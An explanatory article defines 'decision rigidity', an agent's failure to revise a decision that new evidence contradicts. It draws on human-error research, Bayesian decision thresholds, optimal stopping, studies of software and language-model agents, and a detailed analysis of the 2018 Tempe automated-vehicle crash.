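# Decision rigidity: when an agent fails to revise a decision that new evidence contradicts

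## What counts as decision rigidity

A commuter driving to the station decides to take the bridge, which is the shortest route. Two kilometres before the river, an electronic sign reads "Bridge closed". She assumes someone forgot to switch it off after last week's repairs and drives past the turning for the other crossing. She then finds a barrier across the road and has to double back, so she misses her train.

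Decision rigidity occurs when an agent keeps to a decision after sensing evidence that should have changed it, while a change could still have helped. The agent may be a person, a crew, an automatic controller or a piece of software. The term is a descriptive label, not the name of a single established theory. Psychologists, accident investigators and engineers have studied parts of this failure under several other names. Replacing a decision because of new evidence is called revision, and an agent can revise too much as well as too little. For example, a commuter who takes a detour because of a faulty sign might miss a train they would have caught on their usual route.

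### The loop, and what a commitment adds to it

Any agent that acts in a changing world repeats a loop. It senses its surroundings, as when an eye reads a sign or a radar measures a distance. It estimates its situation by combining the new input with what it already believed, then decides what to do and acts. The action changes the world or the agent's place in it, which affects what the agent senses next. An agent that decided afresh on every pass would have no earlier decision to be rigid about, so evidence that changed its estimate enough would change its action immediately.

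Few agents work like that, because commitments are useful. A commitment holds a decision fixed for some time or until some condition is met. It lets the agent build later steps on earlier ones and avoid switching costs, which are the losses caused by changing a decision, regardless of which decision is right. But a commitment also allows the estimate to change without changing the action, so something has to prompt the agent to reconsider.

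*Decision Flexibility* (2013) uses a two-period model. The agent first makes a commitment *c*. It then receives evidence *e* about an uncertain fact *X* and makes a second decision *r*, which may revise the first. The payoff is *v*(*c*, *r*, *X*). The evidence changes the probability the agent assigns to *X*, sometimes enough that the best *r* departs from the original commitment. Revision usually involves some loss, both from gathering the evidence and from switching. In this model, a rigid agent chooses *r* as though *e* had never arrived. An agent is not rigid if it takes *e* into account but keeps its commitment because it finds that the gain from changing is smaller than the loss from switching.

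*DeepRewind* (2026) describes a monitor for research agents, which are programs that search the web and build an answer from what they find. Once an agent commits to a claim, the monitor applies an explicit rule whenever new evidence arrives. It retracts the commitment if qualifying evidence contradicts the claim and the agent's current belief in the claim has fallen below a set threshold. It also retracts any justification that served only that commitment. Because both conditions must hold, a single contrary page is not enough by itself to reopen the question.

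### Five tests

A case counts as decision rigidity if all of the following are true.

1. There was a decision. The agent had settled on an assessment or a course of action before the evidence in question arrived.
2. Evidence against it reached the agent's sensors. Contradicting evidence is input that is more probable if the decision is wrong than if it is right. A machine must have received it as data; a person must have seen, heard or felt it, whatever they then made of it.
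3. That evidence was strong enough to change the decision, given what else the agent knew, what each possible mistake would cost, and the switching cost.
4. It came before the last useful moment, the latest time at which a revision could still prevent the harm.
5. The action did not change before that moment.

The commuter meets all the criteria. She had decided to take the bridge, she read the closure sign, the sign was stronger evidence than her guess that workmen had forgotten to remove it, she had not yet reached the turning, and she drove on. Her last useful chance to change the decision was at the turning, although the failure became visible at the barrier.

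An investigator can also mistake the step where an error becomes visible for the step that caused it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looked for the decisive step, the one that lost the task, in 47 runs of software agents working on code. In 35 of them, it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was only reading files. The point of no return came a median of six steps later, leaving a short window for revision. Judges who labelled the faulty step put 31% of their labels on edits, where the wrong idea was already visible, although only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. The positions are approximate. When ten of the runs were screened again with a larger budget, the decisive step fell within three steps of the first estimate in only six. With a window of about six steps, an error of that size could change the verdict on whether the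 evidence came in time.

People who fail to revise a decision don't always look stubborn. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) list three patterns that earlier research had found in such people. Under "this and nothing else", operators repeat one action or recheck the same readings, and often notice themselves that it isn't working. Under "everything is O.K.", they discount one warning after another. Under "everything but that", they jump between hypotheses and actions but never consider the correct one. These operators are still rigid, even though they keep changing what they do, if they hold throughout to the assumption that rules out the right answer and never take the actions that would have helped.

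Whether the evidence was strong enough is the hardest thing to judge fairly after an accident, because everyone now knows which signals mattered. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, report a study in which anaesthetists rated the same care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as up to standard when it was neutral. In other experiments, people overestimated what they would have known beforehand, even after being warned about this bias. Whoever judges the evidence should therefore use only the record up to the moment in question and, if possible, should not know how the case ended.

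### Where agents lose the update

After an agent senses new evidence, it still has to update its estimate and then its decision before its behavior changes. The evidence can be lost at four points, illustrated here with invented examples.

- The agent does not carry the evidence forward. A delivery robot's camera detects a step in the pavement, and a second later the robot redraws its map from the newest frame alone, in which a passer-by hides the step.
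- The agent explains the evidence away. A nurse reads a dangerously low oxygen value and blames a loose finger clip without looking at the clip.
- The agent changes its belief but not its action. A travel program writes in its notes that the museum closes on Mondays and leaves Monday's museum visit in the itinerary.
- The agent acts on the evidence too late. A ship's officer accepts that the other vessel will not give way, waits for the captain to come up, and orders the turn when there is no longer room for it.

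Each of these failures needs a different fix. Better memory would help the robot but not the travel program, which had the fact and never passed it on to the plan. The officer's problem is revision delay, the time between the arrival of sufficient evidence and the change in action. A delay that is harmless in open water can be fatal in a channel. An engineer can find where revision failed in a machine by aligning its inputs, estimates and commands on a single clock and looking for the last of them that still reflects the evidence. People keep no log of their estimates, so the nearest substitute is often a cockpit or control-room recording, which may show what they said about a reading.

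### Failures and decisions that look similar

Sometimes an agent keeps a wrong belief because the evidence against it never reached the agent. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a pump let a drug that lowers blood pressure run freely into the patient. The pump counted drops, and a continuous stream has none, so its alarm appeared to indicate that nothing was flowing. The physicians switched the pump off as the pressure fell, but the drug kept running. When they later searched for a cause, they saw a device that was off. Its sensor blocked their view of the drip chamber, and an aluminium shield hid the emptying bag. They treated the low pressure correctly, and the patient came to no lasting harm. They held to a wrong belief about the pump, but the equipment concealed most of the evidence that would have corrected it, so the remedy is to change the equipment.

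Software agents can also miss evidence because they don't ask for it. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on nine language models errands such as choosing a restaurant for a group, in simulated cities where places closed and traffic changed while the agent worked. Performance was 70.3% lower in one changing condition and 79.3% lower in another than on matching errands in a city that didn't change. According to Zhou and colleagues, a major cause was that agents often failed to fetch updated information after the world had changed. An agent that never checks again has a sensing failure. If it had been notified that the restaurant's hours were under review and still hadn't checked, the case would be closer to rigidity, because the notice itself is evidence.

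A decision may also have been wrong from the start, given the evidence the agent had at the time. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer to shop, found 23 episodes in which the agent had already come across the best product for its user but ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a relevant fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the user would pay. The study calls the wider pattern premature commitment, in which the agent treats a matter as settled before the evidence supports it. This is a fault in the first decision, and the agent can address it by inquiring further before deciding. Rigidity usually begins with a more reasonable decision. Woods and Cook observe that in cases of fixation, the initial assessment tends to fit the partial information available at the time and goes wrong because the situation changes. An agent can show both faults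 if it decides too early and then resists correction.

Justified persistence can look identical to rigidity from the outside. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a language-model agent ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar the model's internal states were across runs at the fourth step. Greater similarity was associated with more uniform behaviour, but it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity (maximum 1) was 0.903 for questions the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 for those on which it kept giving a wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. The study cannot detect rigidity directly, because it compares separate runs and does not track how a single run responds to contrary evidence, but it does show that firmness alone is a poor sign of rigidity.

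Whether holding on to a decision counts as rigidity depends on the agent's reason for doing so. Cohen (2013), in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning*, argues that the charge of "confirmation bias", the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, rests on too narrow a view of how people should handle conflicting evidence. Strong evidence for a claim can coexist with strong evidence against it, since even strong evidence may be imperfectly tied to the truth. A person who meets contrary evidence may therefore reasonably doubt it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the nurse with the loose clip could appeal to it too. She needed either a reason to distrust that particular reading or a look at the clip. The commuter would have had such a reason if her sign had read "Bridge closed" every day for a month while traffic crossed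 freely. The message would then be about as likely with the bridge open as with it closed, so it would hardly count as contradicting evidence, and she would be right to drive on.

Persistence can also be right when the evidence is good but the change is irreversible. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers advised the flight director, Glynn Lunney, to shut a valve on one of the spacecraft's fuel cells. This was irreversible, so even if the oxygen pressure then recovered, two-thirds of the command and service module's power supply would still be lost. In the exchange, which Woods and colleagues reproduce, Lunney asked whether the falling pressure might be levelling out and repeatedly asked the controller whether he was sure about closing the valve. The controller polled his support team one last time, and Lunney then gave the order. He later called this stalling, but he used the time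 to test the evidence and acted when he had nearly run out of alternatives. The explosion had already closed the valve, but Lunney couldn't have known that, so it doesn't affect whether he was right to wait.

### Revising too readily

False revision is abandoning a sound decision because of noise or misleading evidence. When an agent switches rapidly back and forth near a threshold, engineers call it chattering. A heating controller that starts the boiler below 20 degrees and stops it above 20 will chatter if its thermometer reading wavers by a tenth of a degree around 20. The switching wears out the boiler without making the room any warmer.

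The psychologist Dietrich Dörner uses the term thematic vagabonding for when a person or team jumps from one problem to the next, treats each superficially, and never forms a coherent picture. Woods and Cook describe vagabonding and fixation as breakdowns of the same skill, with people too easy to interrupt in the first and too hard to interrupt in the second. In a control room with frequent nuisance alarms, an operator who took every alarm at face value could not run the plant. Given the same evidence, revising more readily corrects more bad decisions but also discards more good ones, and only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that how practitioners manage this conflict was largely unstudied.

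### The established names

The closest older term is fixation, a person's or crew's failure to revise an assessment as evidence against it arrives. Woods and colleagues define it somewhat more broadly, also counting cues that were only potentially available and that nobody may have observed. Fixation is also called cognitive lockup, and *Cognitive Rigidity*, a page on the medical education site LITFL, uses "cognitive rigidity" in the same sense. Plan continuation means that a crew carries on with its original plan despite cues that it should change plans, whatever its members privately believe. Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief despite information that firmly contradicts it, and it becomes decision rigidity only when some action depends on the belief. Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course, commonly after putting a good deal of money, time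 or reputation into it.

*Resilience mechanisms at work* summarises an established theory, the threat-rigidity thesis of Barry Staw and colleagues, which holds that adverse events cause anxiety and stress, which narrow what people take in and make them fall back on well-learned responses. The thesis proposes a cause of rigidity that doesn't cover every case, since a controller with a badly set threshold can be rigid without any stress. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025), a review of research on the thesis, still calls for clarity about which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. *Resilience mechanisms at work* also classes a habitual response as rigidity if it fails and as "sustainability" if it works. Under the five tests, the classification depends instead on the evidence available at the time, so a decision that turned out badly may have been reasonable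 to keep.

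## Working out when evidence should change a decision

Evidence should change a decision when the expected loss from keeping the decision exceeds the expected loss from changing it. To apply this rule, an agent needs to know how likely the decision is to be wrong, given everything it has sensed so far, and how much loss would result from keeping a wrong decision or changing a right one.

### From readings to a probability

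Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds after an observation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the claim's odds before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

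Alan Turing's Second World War paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* explains the formula with the example of a man who has died in bed. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, two-thirds of those men die in bed, and a quarter of all other men do. The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. Turing adds that the man's father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2.4) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The product of the three ratios is 64, so the odds become 16 to 1. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the three facts are independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who didn't.

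Multiplying many likelihood ratios is awkward, so Turing added their logarithms instead. In his unit, the deciban, a likelihood ratio's value is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 10 equals 10 decibans, and a ratio of 4 equals about 6.

### From a probability to an action

Write *p* for the probability that the current decision is wrong, *M* for the loss if the agent keeps a wrong decision, and *F* for the loss if it abandons a right one. Continuing has an expected loss of *pM*, and changing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The agent should therefore revise when

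*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *M*/*F*)

If every change also carries a switching cost *S*, the expected loss from changing becomes (1 − *p*)*F* + *S*, and the threshold rises.

Medicine uses the same threshold. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the expression above with *M* as the treatment's benefit and *F* as its harm. The threshold can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy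 for a suspicious lung lesion.

### Four agents and one obstacle

A hypothetical vehicle travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². If the brakes act without delay, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 400/14, or 28.6 m. The prior odds of a hazard in the lane are 1 to 999. A collision is treated as 100 times as bad as a needless stop, so the threshold for braking is a probability of 1/101, just under 1%, or odds of 1 to 100. The vehicle's sensor gives readings at 45, 35, 25 and 15 m from the possible hazard, and each reading is four times as probable if the hazard is real than if it is not. In this example, the hazard is real.

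In decibans, the prior odds are −30 and the threshold is −20. The agent needs 10 decibans of evidence before it should brake, and each reading supplies 6.

| Agent | Probability of a hazard after each reading | Threshold | Starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-weight | 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.0%, 20.4% | 0.99% | 35 m | Stops 6.4 m short |
| Half-weight | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% | 0.99% | 15 m | Hits at 13.8 m/s |
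| Memoryless | 0.4% every time | 0.99% | Never | Hits at 20 m/s |
| Surcharge | 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.0%, 20.4% | 2.97% | 25 m | Hits at 7.1 m/s |

The full-weight agent multiplies its odds by every likelihood ratio. After two readings it has 12 decibans, which is enough, and it still has more than 6 m to spare.

The half-weight agent gives each reading half its logarithmic weight, so a ratio of 4 counts as 2. People often under-weight evidence in a similar way. This agent knows the correct threshold and forgets nothing, but it needs four readings to gather as much evidence as the full-weight agent had after two, and by then it is 15 m away. An investigator who saw only its log might call it responsive, because its estimate rises with every reading.

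The memoryless agent weighs the newest reading correctly but discards the earlier ones. It gets 6 decibans each time and never reaches 10, however many readings arrive. The automated test vehicle that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 similarly lost its tracking history. Forgetting can also be partial, which perception researchers call leaky accumulation. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* models it with a discount factor that runs from 0 (no accumulation) to 1 (perfect accumulation). If the example vehicle kept half its accumulated decibans between readings, it would reach 10.5 at the third reading, begin to brake at 25 m, and hit the obstacle at 7.1 m/s.

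The surcharge agent computes the same probabilities as the full-weight agent but adds a switching penalty of 2 to any stop. It therefore brakes only when the probability of a hazard exceeds 3/101, or about 3%. At the 35 m mark it computes a probability of 1.6%, so it keeps driving and brakes one reading too late.

### When the chance to change runs out

Whether the surcharge agent made a mistake at 35 m depends on what the 2 stands for. Suppose every stop really does cost 2, perhaps because following traffic may run into the back of the vehicle. At 35 m, continuing has an expected loss of 1.58 and stopping has one of 2.98. Driving on was then the better bet, and the collision was bad luck. The agent wasn't rigid at that point, because the evidence did not yet justify a change. Its error comes at 25 m, where it pays for a stop that can no longer prevent the collision. If a collision costs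 100 at any speed, this agent would have done better never to brake at all. (If the damage grows with the square of the speed, braking at 25 m still avoids seven-eighths of it, so the last useful moment depends on which harm the designer is counting.)

Now suppose the 2 is a margin that the designer added so that the vehicle would wait for a second or third reading before braking hard enough to throw its passengers forward. At 45 m the margin does no harm, since another reading will arrive while there is still room to stop. At 35 m the next reading will come 3.6 m too late, so the margin should no longer apply. Without it, the comparison is 1.58 against 0.98, and the agent should stop.

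In both versions, the designer gave the agent one threshold for the whole approach. The threshold formula compares changing now with never changing and leaves out the option of changing later. A designer who ignores when that option expires can set the wrong threshold even if every cost is correct.

Automotive engineers have measures for the expiry. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines time-to-brake as the time left until braking must start to avoid a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) also defines time-to-react, the longest such time across a set of manoeuvres such as braking, steering and accelerating. In the example, time-to-brake is 0.82 s at 45 m and 0.32 s at 35 m, and readings come half a second apart. The agent can wait for the next reading at 45 m but not at 35 m, where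 its time-to-brake is shorter than the gap between readings.

The full-weight agent also has little margin for delay. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the vehicle would need 38.6 m, and only the reading at 45 m would come early enough for it to stop. The probability of a hazard at that point is 0.4%, so an agent following the correct rule would drive on and crash. A threshold low enough to prevent this would make the vehicle stop at the first suspicious reading on every empty road. A longer-range sensor or a lower speed would be a better remedy.

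Sequential analysis is the mathematics of when to stop collecting evidence, and its founding text is Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes Wald's procedure, which multiplies the likelihood ratios together after each observation. It accepts one hypothesis if the product reaches an upper constant, accepts the other if the product falls to a lower constant, and otherwise takes another observation. No procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But Wald's test has no deadline and may continue for as long as the evidence is inconclusive.

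Optimal stopping theory handles a deadline by working backwards from the last useful reading. In the braking example, suppose also that the sensor raises an alarm 80% of the time when there is a hazard and 20% of the time when the road is clear. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a quiet reading has one of 1/4.

At 35 m, waiting gains nothing, so the agent should stop if the odds of a hazard exceed 1 to 100. At 45 m, it can stop now, with an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Or it can wait, and stop at 35 m only if the sensor raises another alarm. If it waits, it stops needlessly with probability 0.2(1 − *p*) and misses a real hazard with probability 0.2*p*, for an expected loss of 0.2(1 − *p*) + 20*p*. The two expected losses are equal at odds of 1 to 25, so the threshold probability falls from 3.8% at 45 m to 1% at 35 m.

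On a street where hazards are five times as common (prior odds of 1 to 199), a single alarm at 45 m raises the probability of a hazard to 2.0%. An agent with a fixed 1% threshold would brake immediately, for an expected loss of 0.98. Waiting for one more reading has an expected loss of 0.59, because a quiet reading would probably prevent a needless stop, and the vehicle could still stop if it were another alarm. A fixed threshold can therefore cause false revision early in the approach, even if it is exactly right at the end.

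Zhang, Moustakides and Poor (2016), in *Opportunistic Detection Rules*, solved a general version of this problem, in which an observer may take up to a fixed number of samples, may raise the alarm at any point, and must decide at the last sample. They proved that the threshold at the last sample is the ordinary one set by the prior odds and the costs, and that the earlier thresholds can be calculated by working backward. For the vehicle, the likelihood ratios must multiply to at least 9.99 to meet the final threshold, and two alarms give 16.

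As a deadline approaches, the amount of evidence an agent should demand can fall or rise, depending on how the penalty for an error compares with the penalty for delay. In their examples, Zhang and colleagues penalized the observer for delay whenever there was something to detect. When the penalty for an error was 20 times the penalty for one sample's delay, the best evidence threshold fell over time. When it was only twice as large, the threshold rose, because acting early mattered more than being right.

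Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that when an observer doesn't know exactly when a deadline will fall, the range of probabilities in which it is worth gathering more evidence shrinks with time and finally vanishes. The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong choice. If it is smaller, the observer may prefer to let time run out, and the range can widen. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, conclude from this work that the threshold should start falling earlier if the deadline is shorter or less certain.

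Braking doesn't quite fit these models. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) points out that earlier work took the deadline to be independent of which hypothesis is true, but the vehicle has a deadline only if there is a hazard. A designer should therefore calculate the threshold backwards for the case at hand rather than reuse a curve from another model. Thresholds can also move for reasons other than a deadline. Malhotra and colleagues studied a decision-maker maximizing reward per unit of time over many decisions. They found that the best threshold fell when some decisions were very hard, but rose or stayed level when the decisions were a mixture of easy and moderately hard ones.

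Lowering the threshold also produces more mistakes. In an experiment in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without time pressure, they took a median of 1.19 s and were right 86.8% of the time. With a heavy penalty for answering after 1.4 s, they almost never missed the deadline, but their median time fell to 0.70 s and they were right 77.8% of the time.

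Recent statistical work builds the deadline into the test. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible detection time a value, which may drop to zero at a hard deadline or decline gradually. It shows that the best strategy then depends only on the current time and the total evidence so far, so an agent that meets the paper's assumptions can keep those two running numbers instead of its whole history. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the default hypothesis. The winnings needed for an alarm stay fixed, which keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, but the size of the bets changes. Under certain conditions, the gambler should bet more than usual when behind schedule and less when ahead.

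### What a commitment buys

An agent has legitimate reasons to hold a decision for a while, because running these calculations at every instant and never committing to anything would have several drawbacks.

Working out whether evidence should change a decision takes time and effort. Turing observed that a codebreaker who tried to weigh all the intercepted traffic at once would have no practical method, and that it may be better to estimate from part of the evidence. An agent that must decide within half a second has the same problem. It can compute its thresholds in advance and look them up when it has to act, or it can follow a plan for a fixed interval before reconsidering, provided it chooses the interval well.

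Changes also cause wear, as with the boiler that switches on and off around 20 degrees. The switching cost should include the actual amount of wear. If each application of the brakes does 0.01 units of damage on the example's scale, the threshold rises from 0.99% to 1.00%. A designer who wants a surcharge of 2 needs something other than wear to justify the remaining 1.99.

Other agents may be relying on the commitment, as ships do under the international collision regulations. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk colliding, the one that has the other on her starboard side must keep out of the way, and the other must keep her course and speed, as Lords Briggs and Hamblen set out in a UK Supreme Court judgment. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a vessel that holds her course is easy to avoid, whereas the two could collide if both change course.

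CHIRP, a British charity that runs a confidential reporting scheme for safety incidents, divides the rule into three stages. At first, the vessel must hold her course and do nothing unexpected. Her master may act once it is apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. He must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, and CHIRP stresses that he must still do so in time. In the case CHIRP discusses, the master of a container ship made a small change of speed that the other ship was unlikely to notice, so he risked breaking the commitment without giving the other crew a useful signal.

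Commitment also protects an agent from noise. With the alarm rates above, a vehicle that brakes at any single alarm at 45 or 35 m will stop needlessly on 36% of clear approaches and miss 4% of real hazards. The full-weight agent, which brakes only after both alarms, will stop needlessly on 4% of clear approaches but miss 36% of real hazards. Over a thousand approaches, counting only the readings that come in time, the expected loss is 364 for the single-alarm vehicle and 76 for the full-weight agent. A vehicle that never braked would lose 100, so with the losses assumed here, ignoring the sensor is better than braking at every alarm.

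The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of readings. Taga and colleagues note that a test designed to be checked once, at the end, can raise too many false alarms if the analyst checks it continuously. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), on software that follows objects through video, uses a stricter standard, under which the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit no matter when the monitoring stops. An analyst can meet this standard by multiplying likelihood ratios and waiting for the product to reach a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 9.99, the vehicle would stop on at most about one in ten clear approaches, even if the sensor kept giving readings forever.

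### What the rule needs and often lacks

The calculation is reliable only if the likelihoods are accurate. If the sensor's makers tested it in fine weather, a reading with a nominal likelihood ratio of 4 might have a ratio of only 2 in heavy rain. The half-weight agent would then be reasoning correctly, and the full-weight agent would be overconfident. To show that an agent under-weighted its evidence, an investigator first needs to establish how strong that evidence was under the conditions of the accident.

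The readings must also be independent given the true state of the road, and consecutive readings from one sensor often aren't. A metal sign that produces a false echo at 45 m will probably produce it again at 35 m, and the second echo then adds almost no evidence. If every reading just repeats the first, the correct total is a single ratio of 4, the probability stays at 0.4%, and the memoryless agent is right to drive on. Turing treated successive letters of a cipher as independent, while admitting that this was only a useful approximation. For a vehicle, a second sensor that works on a different physical principle would usually add more information than a tenth reading from the first sensor.

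The hardest part is listing every possible explanation for the evidence. Turing imagined three messages with the same two letters in the same two places. He guessed that the prior chance of a rule requiring this was 1 in 5,000,000, and calculated that three matching messages raised the odds of such a rule to about 60 to 1. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it considered only a permanent rule and pure chance. The rule might have held for that day only, or the letters might have stood for some common pair. He concluded that one must always bear in mind theories nobody has suggested yet.

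The vehicle's two hypotheses, a hazard and a clear road, also leave out other things that can set off its sensor. Suppose a drifting plastic bag is exactly as likely to set off the sensor as a real hazard, and bags are ten times as common. The odds of a hazard against a bag start at 1 to 10 and stay there, because every alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. An agent that considers only "hazard" and "clear" will treat each alarm as more evidence of a hazard, and more readings of the same kind can't correct it. It needs a hypothesis for the bag and an observation that is more likely for one than the other, such as the object moving with the wind.

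## Road accidents: what the vehicle or driver sensed and did

After a real crash, investigators can rarely assign an exact likelihood ratio to each reading. But modern vehicles often record enough data to make a table of what the agent sensed, estimated and did at each moment.

A crash may involve several decisions, so the investigator has to choose which one to examine. The investigator then uses speeds and distances to work out the last moment when changing that decision could still have helped, ideally before weighing the evidence, to limit the effect of hindsight.

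### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing a lit road from the vehicle's left, outside a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system that Uber had installed. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The following table condenses the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The decision in question is the plan to continue along the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

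| Seconds before impact | Sensed | Estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and estimates a speed | A vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an object | "Other", static | Continues |
| 4.2 | Lidar detects an object | A vehicle, static | Continues |
| 3.9 | Lidar detects an object | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar detects an object | Alternates between a vehicle and "other" | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
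| 2.6 | Lidar detects an object | A bicycle, static | Continues |
| 2.5 | Lidar detects an object | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Lidar detects an object | "Other", static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Lidar detects an object | A bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | Recognises an emergency at 43 mph and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Lidar detects an object | A bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
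| 0.02 | No new detection listed | No new estimate listed | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The SUV slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Someone looking only at the speed could mistake this for a response to the woman.

Video can also mislead investigators. The forward-facing cameras show the woman only in the last two seconds, but radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the footage suggests.

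The driving system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical for its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Each time an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

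The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept changing its label for her. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

This resembles the memoryless agent in the braking example, except that the SUV lost its history only when a label changed. Between changes it built up a short history, but its predictions were still wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. The goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, which it never did. So keeping the history might not have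 been enough unless the software also had a hypothesis that fitted it.

Evidence that the woman was neither a stationary object nor a vehicle keeping to its lane appears to have come in time for the SUV to stop. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Within those limits, and given the recorded speeds, the SUV would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop short of her. By then, at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved nearly 5 m sideways since the first detection, more than the 4.1 m width of a through lane there.

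The case meets the five tests for decision rigidity. The SUV had a plan, and its sensors received strong evidence against that plan while the SUV could still stop, but the plan did not change in time.

### The second of suppressed braking

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, a feature the company called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator could take over. Uber said it added the feature because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Action suppression is a kind of persistence check, a rule that a signal must last for some time before the agent acts on it.

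The concern about needless braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they show that a car that braked hard for no reason would risk being rear-ended.

The one-second suppression began when the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. After the wait, the system would apply its maximum permitted braking only if that was now enough to prevent the collision. But the vehicle got closer to the obstacle during that second, so the permitted braking could become sufficient only if the obstacle moved out of the way or the system changed its estimate.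 If the hazard was real and stayed in the vehicle's path, these rules practically guaranteed that the system would never brake hard.

The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only lessen an impact, and relied on the operator to brake in those cases. This design treats every collision that the system cannot prevent as equally bad, whatever the speed. It also left the operator very little time to react, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact rather than when the system began suppressing braking.

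Removing the wait alone would not have prevented a high-speed impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 22 or 23 mph, at which the SUV would have had about a third of the kinetic energy it had in the actual crash.

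The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Unlike the driving system, which had the evidence and kept to its plan, she did not see the evidence during those five seconds, so her failure was one of sensing.

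### Labels that changed too easily and a plan that changed too little

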